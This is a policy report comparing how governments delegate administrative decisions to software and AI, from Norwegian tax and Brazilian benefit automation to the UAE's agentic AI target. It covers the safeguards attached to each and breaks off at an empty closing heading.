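# Which states will delegate public administration to AI first, and with what safeguards

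## What does it mean to hand public administration to AI?

Public administration is the part of government that carries out the laws a legislature passes. Its staff issue permits, assess taxes, pay benefits, keep registers and buy goods and services. Computers have done some of this work since the 1960s. Some governments now want artificial intelligence to make decisions and run whole procedures that officials used to handle. Which states will delegate the most and soonest, and with what safeguards, depends a good deal on what exactly they hand over.

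The basic unit of public administration is the administrative decision, in which a public body settles a particular person's or firm's rights or duties. Examples include building permits, tax bills and denials of parole. A statute that sets the tax rate is not an administrative decision, because it applies to everybody. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, points out that the concept exists across legal traditions under different names, such as "adjudication" in the United States and *Verwaltungsakt* in Germany, so countries are at least comparable on this point. Roehl also notes that in every such decision the authority interprets the law, knows the field and can impose penalties, while the citizen usually has none of these advantages. Duties to give reasons and to treat like cases alike exist partly to reduce this imbalance.

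An automated decision is an administrative decision that takes effect without a human deciding the individual case. A ministry that hands work to AI gives up the labour and some of the judgement, but remains legally responsible for the result. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) describes a principle of non-delegation, under which an authority cannot pass its responsibility to a software supplier or use "the computer says no" as an excuse.

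### Bound and discretionary decisions

In a bound decision, the law leaves the official no choice, as when it sets the fine for a speed recorded by a camera. Other laws give officials discretion, which means they can choose between lawful outcomes. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) gives the example of a hospital waiting list, where somebody has to balance a patient's age against the severity of the illness and other factors.

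Ferrari Zumbini, who compares a dozen or so legal systems, thinks practice no longer matches administrative lawyers' long-held assumption that bound decisions suit machines and discretionary ones need people. Officials still make some bound decisions by hand, because they lack money or training or because politicians prefer it. Automating a patient waiting list moves discretion to an earlier stage rather than removing it, since somebody must fix the weights for age and severity before the software ranks its first patient. The same happens when a town orders an algorithm to plan its bus routes. Short journeys, low costs and wide coverage conflict, and if the town hall does not rank them, the programmer will, perhaps without noticing.

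National laws differ on how far administrative decisions can be automated. Germany generally allows full automation only for decisions in which the law leaves officials no discretion, while Italy's 2025 statute limits AI to a supporting role. British courts can object when an authority applies a fixed rule where the law gives it discretion.

A benefits law may say that anyone unable to work *shall* receive a payment, which leaves no choice of outcome. But deciding whether a particular person is unable to work requires assessment, and two careful doctors can disagree. The German rule, as Ferrari Zumbini describes it, excludes assessment as well as discretion in the strict sense.

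### Rules, learned models and agents

"AI in government" covers several sorts of software, including rule-based systems and learned models. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as "pay the benefit if the child is under 18 and lives in the country." A learned model uses patterns found in past data to produce a score or a classification, such as an estimate of what a house is worth. Many systems combine the two. Roehl and Crompvoets found rule-based systems used alongside supervised machine learning in Danish property valuation and alongside image recognition in farm subsidies.

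An AI agent carries out a task of several steps by itself, using tools and records. It might read an application, look up a register, write to the applicant for a missing document and then prepare the decision. Governments call the use of such systems "agentic AI", but *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that the term has no universally accepted definition and that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, had found about ten. The OECD's note *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision.

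The sophistication of a country's AI is a poor guide to how much administration the country has delegated. A forty-year-old rule-based program may issue fines without supervision, while a state-of-the-art language model only summarises letters. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a survey covering 2023 and 2024, found roughly this pattern. Civil servants mostly used generative AI, the kind that produces text, to draft, search and summarise, and few governments used it in high-stakes decisions.

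### Five levels of delegation

Roehl describes automation as a continuum, from software that fetches data for an official, to software that suggests a decision, to decisions that involve no official. Comparing countries requires slightly finer steps, so the table applies a five-level scale to two invented cases, a resident's parking permit and a disability benefit.

| Level of delegation | Resident's parking permit | Disability benefit |
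|---|---|---|
| 1. The system informs | A clerk sees the applicant's address and car registration on one screen | An assessor receives a summary of the medical file |
| 2. It recommends | It marks the application as meeting the conditions | It suggests a degree of incapacity |
| 3. It drafts for signature | The clerk signs a finished permit | The assessor signs a finished award or refusal, with reasons |
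| 4. It decides defined cases alone | It issues the permit if address, car and household quota match, and sends the rest to a clerk | It renews awards for listed permanent conditions, and sends the rest to an assessor |
| 5. It runs the whole process, including exceptions | It also settles the company car, the disputed address and the live-in carer | It also requests evidence, weighs conflicting medical reports and rules on pleas of hardship |

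For the parking permit, the first three levels hardly matter, because the clerk could check the same facts in a minute. The first real legal question arises at level 4, where no official decides the case and the authority needs to know whether the law allows this. For a bound decision, the answer can often be yes. Mistakes also do little harm and are easy to correct. Level 5 is harder than it looks, because even a simple scheme leaves room for discretion in its exceptions. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a carer who sleeps at the house four nights a week counts as a resident.

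The disability benefit becomes morally difficult much sooner. Even at level 1, a summary may leave out a symptom, and the assessor may never learn of it. At level 2, the assessor starts from the suggested figure and has to find a reason to depart from it. Ferrari Zumbini discusses this danger as automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's answer. At level 3, the official signs her name to reasons that she did not form. In law, all of these remain human decisions, so the moral difficulty comes at least two levels before the legal one. A rule that applies only when no human is involved will not address it.

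Level 4 can be defensible even here if the defined cases are narrow enough. For example, an authority might let the system grant applications but never refuse them, so that a person still makes every unfavourable decision. This would protect applicants from mistaken refusals better than it would protect the budget from mistaken grants. At level 5, the system would judge contested evidence about someone's body and livelihood, as well as any plea that the ordinary rule is unfair in their case.

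Level 4 is already in use. In three of the four Danish policy areas that Roehl and Crompvoets studied (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), systems made 70 to 80% of decisions on their own and passed complex or incomplete cases to officials. The fourth area, the return to work after long illness, is the closest to the disability case. There, officials handled every file and talked to the people concerned fairly often, while software compiled data and suggested the next step.

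### Where the discretion goes

The classic account of this change, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), predates today's AI. It follows two Dutch operations over several decades. It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, the welfare worker or police officer who meets citizens in person and whose many small choices in effect become the policy.

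Student grants started out that way. Officials knew their applicants and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They also gave some young women less money because women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department, seeing a student arrive by car, concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step forced the agency to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were formally in charge but merely pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, so a system that was nominally level 3 was close to level 4 in practice.

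A new Student Finance Act in 1986 spelled out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had judged applications. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Later the students entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff design and maintain the software, manage the process, or answer questions and complaints, but don't handle ordinary cases.

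Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances of a speeding offence. Then the legislature moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, and cameras and a central collection agency took over, with a fixed fine for each offence. Before the change, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might have received a lower fine, but the new law did not permit this.

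In both cases the legislature rewrote the law so that a computer could apply it. Bovens and Zouridis list the conditions that favour this shift: statutes with an if/then structure, very large numbers of similar cases, and a centralised agency. The first is partly a political choice, because a government that can rewrite its statutes quickly can turn discretionary decisions into rule-bound ones and so increase the amount of work it is allowed to automate.

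When the Dutch agencies automated their decisions, discretion passed to the designers, lawyers and IT experts who chose the definitions, interpreted vague terms and linked the databases. They coded their reading of the student travel-expense rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. Bovens and Zouridis do not regret the loss of the old system, because software is not swayed by what an official happens to notice or by personal opinions. They worry instead that rigid software can be arbitrary because it ignores circumstances altogether. They also report research by Groothuis and Svensson in which expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions when they supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. This is a single study of old rule-based software, but it is a reason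 to doubt the assumption that partial automation is safer.

Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found the pattern further advanced. Computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90% of 11 million yearly tax returns. Officials handled the rest, but software largely determined which cases those were. The decision rules were so deeply embedded in decades of accumulated code that even the IT experts could not isolate them. The paper limits these claims to large "decision factories" and does not extend them to schools, courts or social work. It also leaves AI aside, except to predict that AI will replace the engineers and data analysts in turn. If an AI agent works out its own steps, part of the discretion may rest with nobody in particular, because the legislature did not settle the point, no official considered it, and the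 programmer did not foresee it.

### Safeguards before, during and after use

The protections that governments attach to automated decisions are easiest to compare by the moment at which they act.

Before an authority lets a system make decisions, it needs a legal basis for doing so. It may also have to write an impact assessment of the system's risks and enter the system in a public algorithm register, which states each system's purpose and the body responsible for it. Canada requires federal departments to complete and publish such an assessment before they deploy an automated decision system. The Dutch register lists over 1,300 algorithms. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis asked for similar measures, namely a review of how new rules would translate into software and public access to the decision trees.

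While the system runs, the main safeguard is human review by an official with the power to change the outcome. Other safeguards during this stage include limits on what the system may do, such as a cap on the sums it can award or a ban on refusals, and logs that let someone later reconstruct which data and steps led to a decision. Human review can also come after the decision, when a citizen objects and an official looks at the file for the first time.

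The safeguards after a decision are reasons, appeal, audit and compensation. Reasons have to come first in practice, because a person who does not know why the authority refused her can hardly argue that it was wrong. Ferrari Zumbini sees an emerging right to challenge the algorithm as well as the individual decision. Technical limits can also prevent correction. Zouridis and colleagues found that the Dutch systems could not easily apply a decision retroactively, and that staff could only attach a note to a wrong entry, not delete it.

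As governments delegate more, individual cases get less review, so the other protections have to be stronger. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that full automation requires strict testing and narrow limits beforehand, and easy ways to challenge decisions and regular checks of outcomes afterwards. Few governments were equipped for that in 2023 and 2024. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, which lacks data for Germany and the United States, 14 required a risk assessment before use, 11 audited systems afterwards and six kept an open register.

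### What counts as first

A state can be first to announce that it will delegate administration to AI, first to deploy AI, or first to have most of its administrative decisions made without a human. Different states lead on each measure. The United Arab Emirates is a strong candidate for first to announce, with its 50% target for agentic AI in government, but a target shows only intent. Deployment barely distinguishes countries any more, because even a chatbot on a municipal website would count, and 35 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey already used AI somewhere in government.

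This report measures delegation by the share of administrative decisions that take effect without a human deciding the case. This measure is closest to what people mean by handing over administration. It counts old rule-based software along with learned models and agents, because the citizen who receives the decision is in the same position whichever system made it.

Ranking countries by the share of decisions they automate has two weaknesses. First, volume can outweigh importance. Danish property valuation produces about 1.7 million decisions a year, compared with about 40,000 for the illness benefits that Roehl and Crompvoets studied, so a country could climb the ranking by automating one trivial, high-volume procedure. The share therefore has to be read together with the kind of decision and the level of delegation. Second, a country whose law requires a human signature will score low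 even if officials sign decisions without reading them.

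## Which administrative tasks are machines already deciding?

The clearest cases of software deciding alone involve money and rely on facts already reported to the state. A program works out a tax bill from what banks and employers have filed, or an unemployment benefit from a record of past jobs. Governments automated these tasks before language models arrived, and the reasons they came first help predict what AI will take over next.

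Surveys of AI use show only indirectly which administrative tasks machines are already deciding. The OECD found that, of 36 member countries, 31 used AI somewhere in their internal processes, 27 in public services, 13 in policymaking and 12 in oversight. These figures are from 2023 and 2024, so they are already old, and they exclude Germany and the United States. AI use had also grown faster in internal processes and public services than in policymaking since the previous round. The OECD attributes this partly to the fact that sorting documents is a structured task, while policymaking involves judgements that people can contest and needs data that are harder to assemble.

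A government can use AI while delegating very little to it. Iceland's chatbot Askur handles 90% of citizens' correspondence, and a Korean system drafts tender documents for procurement officials. As the OECD describes them, neither system decides anyone's rights.

### Norwegian tax and Estonian unemployment benefit

The Norwegian tax authority sends people a tax return it has already filled in. According to PwC's *Individual* (2026), a guide to Norwegian income tax, anyone with nothing to change need not file. The authority treats silence as acceptance and bases the assessment on its own draft. Employers and banks supply most of the figures, so the great majority of employees only have to glance at them, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Tax filing deadline nears*.

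The Norwegian Tax Administration's *Privacy policy* states that "no examiners will look at the cases" when its systems calculate tax, impose certain fines or select people for audit. Anyone significantly affected can demand manual processing and can appeal. As an indication of scale, Statistics Norway counts about 4.1 million residents with assessed taxes. The tax calculation is rule-based and reaches level 4, where the system decides defined cases alone.

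Tax mistakes are easy to fix. The Local's *Everything you need to know about Norway's final tax settlements* (2025) explains that Norwegian taxpayers who have forgotten something can log in, change the return and submit it again, even after the final assessment. A wrong tax bill is unpleasant, but for most people the state can correct it by refunding the money.

Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund goes further by using software to refuse claims as well as grant them. *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration* (Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, 2023) describes the test it applies. Applicants must be registered as unemployed, have at least 12 months of insurance in the previous 36, and generally have lost their last job involuntarily. The program checks each condition in a state register. If all three hold, it grants the benefit, and if one fails, it issues a refusal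 with reasons. The law leaves no room for discretion, so fixed rules are enough to reach level 4. The Fund introduced the system cautiously, automating grants in October 2019 and refusals only in February 2023.

Zolkin and colleagues argue that the Fund need not hear applicants before it decides, since nothing they say could change the data in the registers. This seems hasty, because the employer reports why a job ended and may be in dispute with the applicant. If the employer has recorded a dismissal as a resignation, the software will apply the law correctly to a false fact, and the applicant will have to challenge the refusal afterwards. Zolkin works for the Fund, so the article may be slightly biased in its favour.

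The same Fund also has an AI tool that estimates a person's risk of long-term unemployment. Unlike the fixed rules, this tool doesn't make decisions. Its supplier, Nortal, describes it as support for counsellors, who decide for themselves where to put their effort.

### Dutch traffic fines

Dutch traffic fines look like the clearest case of machines already deciding an administrative task. The collection agency CJIB's yearly count, *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026), lists 7,570,861 fines. About 92% went to the holder of a number plate rather than to a driver an officer had stopped. In January 2026 the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Rechtspleging en Rechtshandhaving (2026) wrote that automatic systems impose most of these fines.

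In practice, an official still decides each traffic fine. De Wilde and Nauta's *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (2025), a government-commissioned evaluation, found that machines detect about three quarters of the offences. But officers at CJIB manually check every camera photo for an offence. Software then sets the amount from a fixed tariff. The vehicle authority compares registers every day to find uninsured cars. An algorithm produces the list and an officer decides on each fine, although one appeal court used to assume that the whole process was automatic. On the five-level scale, this is closer to level 3, in which an official signs what the machine has prepared, than to level 4.

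The fines are still useful evidence, because the Netherlands publishes what happens to them. In 2023 people appealed against just over 6% of fines, and a third of those appeals succeeded, so the authorities annulled roughly 2% of all fines. That figure is not an error rate, because many people pay a small fine that they think is wrong, and a prosecutor can also cancel a fine if it seems unreasonable in the circumstances.

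Correction costs much more for someone who does not open the letters, because the fine rises by half after the first reminder and then doubles, which triples the original sum. De Wilde and Nauta recall that owners of scrapped cars, or of a moped lying in pieces in a shed, used to receive a new fine for lack of insurance every three months. Some were detained over the debt. Since June 2025 CJIB has been able to waive the surcharges in cases of hardship. By the end of February 2026 it had received about 760 requests and granted nearly 390, about half, according to a government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Those numbers are tiny compared with the seven million fines a year.

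Cameras are also starting to detect offences that are harder to identify. Security Management's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025* reports that new cameras that photograph drivers holding a phone caught over 73,000 people in 2025, and that the authorities planned to have 50 of these cameras by the end of 2026. Telling whether a blurred object is a phone takes more judgement than reading a speed, so the officer's check of the photo matters more for these offences.

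### Brazilian social security claims

Brazil has automated much more difficult claims than these. Its social security institute, INSS, lets software decide on retirement pensions, survivors' pensions, maternity pay and other benefits. According to O Popular's *INSS aumenta análise de aposentadorias por robôs e nega benefício*, the share of claims that INSS analysed automatically rose from 10% in 2021 to 23% in 2023, at a time when about 1.8 million people were waiting for an answer. INSS set a target of 55% for the end of 2025.

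INSS's *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), a report by its internal auditors, describes the process. A claimant fills in an online form, answers some extra questions and attaches documents. The system compares the answers with government databases and flags discrepancies. A machine-learning tool has already searched the backlog for groups of similar claims that look suitable for automatic treatment. When a new claim matches one of these groups, a second program carries out a scripted action, which may be to send the claim to the benefits system for a decision, ask for more documents or refuse the claim. This is a level 4 system in which a learned model helps choose the cases the machine handles and fixed rules decide them.

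In the first half of 2025, the software closed 543,419 claims for the six benefits the auditors examined. It refused slightly more than half of them.

Brazil's federal audit court found errors in 10.94% of the automatic refusals from January to May 2024, against 13.2% of the refusals that officials made by hand in 2023, the news agency Folhapress reported. The two rates are hard to compare because officials receive the complicated files that the software cannot handle. Officials also work under productivity targets, which many of them told the court count for more than quality. An error rate of 11% on the simpler cases could well be the worse result. In a further 28.64% of the automatic cases, the court found inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal. INSS replied that its own technical supervision upheld about 92% of the decisions it checked.

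Internal auditors examined 261 automatic refusals, and their findings help explain the errors. In 110 cases, the refusal was based on answers that contradicted the claimant's own documents or the national register of employment and contributions. Many claimants had presumably misunderstood a question, and the software accepted their answers. In 78 of the 261 cases the person applied again, and one person made ten applications within six months, so some of the work that automation had removed from the queue returned to it. INSS's only indicator for the whole operation was the share of claims closed automatically, which did not separate grants from refusals, and measuring performance this way makes it easy to automate too much.

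Grants can be wrong as well. The software ignores periods of work that have a query against them in the register, so a claimant may receive a smaller pension than the law provides without learning that one missing document would have raised it. In June 2026 the audit court gave INSS 180 days to start paying the undisputed amount and to tell claimants what is missing, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026). The court also found that INSS was struggling to raise its share of automatic grants, partly because the register contains errors and pension law is complex.

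### Why some tasks go early

These systems tend to handle many cases, draw on complete registers, involve little discretion and make errors that are cheap to correct. Volume matters because writing and testing the rules costs about the same for a thousand cases as for a million. Discretion is an obstacle for the reasons Bovens and Zouridis gave.

Registers probably matter most. The Norwegian tax calculation looks easy because employers and banks have already done the hard part, establishing what each person earned. Estonia's Fund also relies on employers, who must record why a job ended. Where nobody has to record the facts, an official must find them out, because software that only applies rules can't.

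How easily a mistake can be corrected depends partly on what is at stake. A taxpayer can wait for a refund, but a refused pension may threaten a claimant's subsistence, as the minister in charge of the Brazilian audit warned in Correio da Manhã (2025). Correction is also easier when people can see the mistake. Norwegians receive the figures before the assessment and can compare them with their payslips, whereas a Brazilian pensioner may never learn which years the software omitted.

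These features don't always predict which tasks governments automate. Dutch speeding fines have enormous volume and a fixed tariff, yet an officer still looks at every photo. Brazil automated despite a faulty register because it had a long queue. The features may be a better guide to where automation works than to where governments will try it.

Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 40,000 people, was the first municipality in the country to introduce fully automated decisions in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation. The decisions concerned social assistance, the payment of last resort for people who have no other means, where one would expect caseworkers to use their judgement. The town also had few applications to process, just over 300 a month according to UiPath, which sold it the software.

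Trelleborg made automation possible by splitting the benefit in two. Slides by the unit's manager, Schlyter (2018), show a process of gathering information, calculating, deciding and paying, with "other expenses above norm" as a separate item. The standard allowance is close to a bound decision once the town knows a household's income and size. Most of the discretion lies in requests for something extra. The town used robotic process automation, cheap software that follows a script to carry out a clerk's steps in existing programs. Small towns can buy this software ready-made, so Trelleborg did not need millions of cases to justify the cost. The town also made a political choice to put getting people into work first, which the slides contrast with a model that focuses on the right to support. A department that puts work first can treat the payment as a formality and automate it.

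According to the Eticas Foundation, the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3, and the town reported far fewer recipients. The results are hard to judge because fewer recipients could mean that more people found jobs, or that more people in need gave up or were wrongly refused. The foundation adds that the town had not told applicants about the automation.

Few other towns went as far as Trelleborg. *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 10% of Swedish municipalities use such software for social assistance. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes the usual arrangement, level 2 or 3, in which the robot proposes a decision and a social worker may review it. Doubts about whether municipalities could legally delegate decisions to a machine also contributed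 to their caution. Trelleborg shows that low volume and a discretionary benefit do not rule out early automation, but the caution of the other 90% suggests that these conditions still discourage it.

### What language models and agents add

Rule-based software cannot decide a case when the facts are not in a register or the case does not fit the form, so officials handle these cases, as they do in Denmark. Agencies will probably use AI for them next, before using it in fields such as child protection, where no decisions have been automated. For schemes that are already partly automated, agencies have the data and an appeal procedure, and the cases left to officials take the most staff time.

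The ability to read free text would make the most immediate difference. Many of the mistaken answers in Brazil contradicted a document that the claimant had attached. A language model could read the attachment, detect the contradiction and prompt the claimant to resolve it. The model would not need to decide anything, because it could pass the corrected facts to the old rule-based program, which would apply the law as before. The danger is that if the model misreads a document, the program receives the error in the same form as a correct register entry, and no later step would flag it.

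Handling exceptions is a more ambitious use. The INSS auditors found that the software had refused rural workers whose self-declared periods of work were still awaiting confirmation, although the institute's rules required it to send those cases to an official. A fixed script repeats this mistake until somebody rewrites it. A language model might recognise an unusual case even if nobody has listed that kind of case in advance. But if the model also decides the case, it is exercising discretion, which takes the system to level 5.

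An agent could also work across agencies. The Dutch vehicle authority sometimes treats a car as uninsured only because the insurer has failed to enter it in the register. The owner then gets a letter and has six weeks to sort it out. An agent with the right access could check with the insurer first, and the owner might never need to know. But it would need to read, and perhaps change, records that belong to others, so a single mistake could spread further than it does now.

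The Brazilian and Dutch figures describe scripted rules and officers with photographs, so they don't show how accurately a language model would read a medical report. The OECD gives two more relevant figures. Korea's drafting system, which includes generative AI, achieved 99.9% compliance with procurement regulations and cut preparation time by 70%. That is impressive, but a tender document can comply with every regulation and still specify the wrong thing, and an official remains responsible for it. Iceland's 90% is the share of messages its chatbot handles, not the share of its answers that are right.

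Neither figure measures how often a model would wrongly refuse a benefit. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey had measured any effect of their AI systems, financial or otherwise. The survey predates the current models, which are far more capable, so the caution of 2024 does not prove that the technology cannot do the work. A useful trial would give the same files to a model and to experienced officials and count wrong grants separately from wrong refusals. The Brazilian audit could not make this comparison because the software and the staff had never decided the same cases.

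## What has the United Arab Emirates promised, and what is running?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) aims to move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI by spring 2028, the most ambitious target any government has set. At the end of November 2026 it had a strategy, a shared technical platform and a few working agents. As officials describe them, none of these agents decides a resident's case alone.

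The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Federal bodies handle passports and corporate tax, among other things, while each emirate runs many everyday services itself. The two largest emirates, Abu Dhabi and Dubai, have their own AI programmes. Most public information about these programmes comes from the government, and newspapers often reprint reports by its news agency, WAM. This information is much better evidence of what the government intends than of how well the programmes work.

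### From the April target to the November strategy

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the target in April 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, federal bodies are to redesign their procedures around AI and use it for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Cabinet also approved one policy that makes digital records the official source of core data and another that lets public bodies share data so that people supply it only once. These policies may matter more than the agents, since the Norwegian and Estonian systems work only because the facts they need are already in registers.

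In May the Cabinet approved a framework that puts a team in every federal entity, headed by its minister or director, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Each team sets its own targets and indicators. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert and a plan to train all 80,000 federal employees. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first AI government service bundles* calls the list the programme's "first tangible delivery", but the Cabinet had only chosen the services. Two days later, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials, the government launched its first four agents.

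In June, 50 federal entities were each given 90 days to choose a service or operation and prepare it for agentic AI. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, which runs the project, and the Presidential Court then promised to convert 75% of their own work to agentic AI, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

The programme expanded to the Cabinet in September. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of proposals and recommend what to do. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, without explaining how ministers and software would divide the work.

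On 23 November the government unveiled Mira, a personal assistant that people will use to request public services. Two days later the Cabinet approved an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies will build and run their agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 partners had joined FedAI by 27 November. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them.

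The strategy repeats the 50% target and adds others, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Government operations should take at least 50% less time, and the "quality and accuracy" of outputs should improve by 90%. The 90% figure is hard to interpret. An office that already decides 95% of its cases correctly can't become 90% more accurate, though it could make 90% fewer errors.

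Some of the ambitions may have become more modest since the spring. In May Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, spoke of making complex decisions ten times faster, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). The later target, halving the time a task takes, would only double the speed. It is easier to believe, though the two targets cover slightly different work.

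### What is live and what is announced

The table places the main federal systems on the five levels of delegation. The levels are inferred from short official descriptions, so a system may do more or less than its description suggests.

| System | Status at the end of November 2026 | What officials say it does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Launched in May | Supports buying teams and speeds up sourcing | 1 or 2 |
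| Tax auditing agent | Launched in May | Helps to verify data and review tax | 1 or 2 |
| "Customer happiness" agent | Launched in May | Finds information for service staff | 1 |
| Technical support agent | Launched in May | Manages IT services and helps technicians | None, because it makes no administrative decisions |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Approved in September | Analyses policies and laws and makes recommendations | 2, but for policy, not individual cases |
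| Mira | Due from March 2027 | Takes requests, gathers data and prepares documents | Unknown |

The tax auditing agent comes closest to deciding people's obligations. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* credits it with faster audits and better compliance but does not mention any power to issue tax assessments. A human auditor presumably decides what to do with its findings. If so, the agent has less authority than the much older rule-based software that calculates Norwegian tax bills. The technical support agent may well act without asking anybody, but tasks such as restarting a server don't determine anyone's rights.

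Al Gergawi said at a retreat in May that his ministry was already running about 140 AI assistants on an internal platform called GovAI. At the same retreat, the state oil company, ADNOC, reported 115 agents in its corporate services and another 3,000 models that employees had built for their own jobs. Such totals are hard to interpret without a description of what each tool does, because an organisation can reach a large number by counting every small helper.

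Ordinary software may already make more decisions than the new agents do. Some federal digital services probably renew a document or issue a certificate automatically when the data match. The government doesn't publish how many, so the UAE's position at level 4 is unknown and could be higher than the table suggests.

Mira, an AI assistant, is the most visible promise. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that Mira will start with services such as residency, identity documents, passport renewal, education and healthcare. The government aims to offer all its services through Mira by the end of 2027. Users will explain what they need in their own language, and Mira will find the right authority, draw on information public bodies hold and present the necessary documents for them.

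All of this concerns the application. An officer might still have to approve a completed passport renewal, or a program might approve it at once, and the user might not notice the difference. Mira will also act for the applicant and the government at the same time. The Brazilian claimants who misunderstood a question on a form gave the answer themselves, but if Mira attaches the wrong document and the authority refuses the request, it may be hard to establish whose mistake that was.

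The Cabinet has ordered every federal entity to connect its services to Mira by approved dates. Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026) reports a workshop on 30 November to speed up their preparations, which were therefore still under way four months before the launch.

The 90-day projects should have provided the first broad evidence of results. Zawya describes three phases, in which each entity chose a service, designed a new procedure and planned how to carry it out. The rules referred to a "launch" within 90 days, but the last phase was to produce only technical requirements and initial plans. In September a ministerial council reviewed this first stage. According to Middle East AI News, the stage consisted of building skills, surveying services and setting priorities, and the projects entities had submitted would be launched in the next stage.

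The 90 days seem to have produced about 50 plans, which is reasonable for three months' work, but not 50 working agents. The government does not appear to have published results for each entity. It may have more figures than it has released, since progress with AI was on the agenda at its annual meetings on 8–10 November.

### Abu Dhabi and Dubai

Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027, a year before the federal deadline. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2026) says that in 2025 it expanded its digital infrastructure and continued to deploy AI. "AI-native" has no fixed meaning, so Abu Dhabi could call many different outcomes a success in 2027.

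Abu Dhabi has a good base to build on. Its app, Tamm, brings together more than 1,200 services, and Dubai's equivalent, DubaiNow, has 380, according to a caption in *Mira is a milestone* (Bin Bishr, 2026). Residents use the apps for tasks such as paying bills and renewing vehicle registrations.

According to headlines published alongside Gokulan's report, Abu Dhabi has also launched an initiative with OpenAI to speed up public services and is making its government rules readable by AI. The readable rules could matter more than another assistant, because software can apply a rule it can read. But as with the Dutch student grants, whoever translates a rule has to decide what its vague terms mean, and a court may later disagree. Abu Dhabi should publish its translations next to the legal texts so that applicants and lawyers can compare them.

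Dubai is at an earlier stage with agents. In October it started an accelerator that will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). These uses are only candidates, so they don't count as running systems.

### Half of what?

The government has not said what it will count toward its 50% target. In 2025, federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 digital services. Half would be 817 services or 154 million transactions. These two targets would be equivalent only if every service handled the same number of transactions, about 189,000 a year.

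A few services are usually far busier than the rest. The government has not published how much each one is used, but if usage follows a common pattern, the second most popular service has half as many transactions as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. The 30 busiest services would then account for half of all transactions, so the government could reach that half by converting less than 2% of its services. If it instead converted the 817 least-used services, it could announce that agentic AI powered half of its services, although roughly 91% of transactions would go on as before.

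The criteria entities use to choose their projects are encouraging. Zawya reports that they include the number of transactions and beneficiaries, clear procedures and up-to-date data. These criteria favour busy services and resemble the features that made tax and benefits early candidates elsewhere.

The total is even less certain because "operations" include internal work such as human resources, finance and audit. In May the project had separate tracks for operations and services, each with its own 50% target, but the November strategy gives a single figure of 50% for "operations, services and procedures". If the government counts them together, it could reach 50% mainly by converting internal work.

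It is also unclear when a service counts as converted. The strategy calls for models "supported by" agentic AI, which covers both an agent that finds a file for a clerk (level 1) and one that approves the application (level 4).

Even a precise count of transactions would not show how many administrative decisions the government has automated. Paying a fee counts as a transaction but involves no new decision, while a single refused residence permit can force a family to leave. The federal total also omits services run by the individual emirates.

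The deadline has also become slightly unclear. Two years from the announcement is April 2028, but in October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, still spoke of delivering half of federal services through AI agents within the next two years, which would allow another six months.

### Who is supposed to decide?

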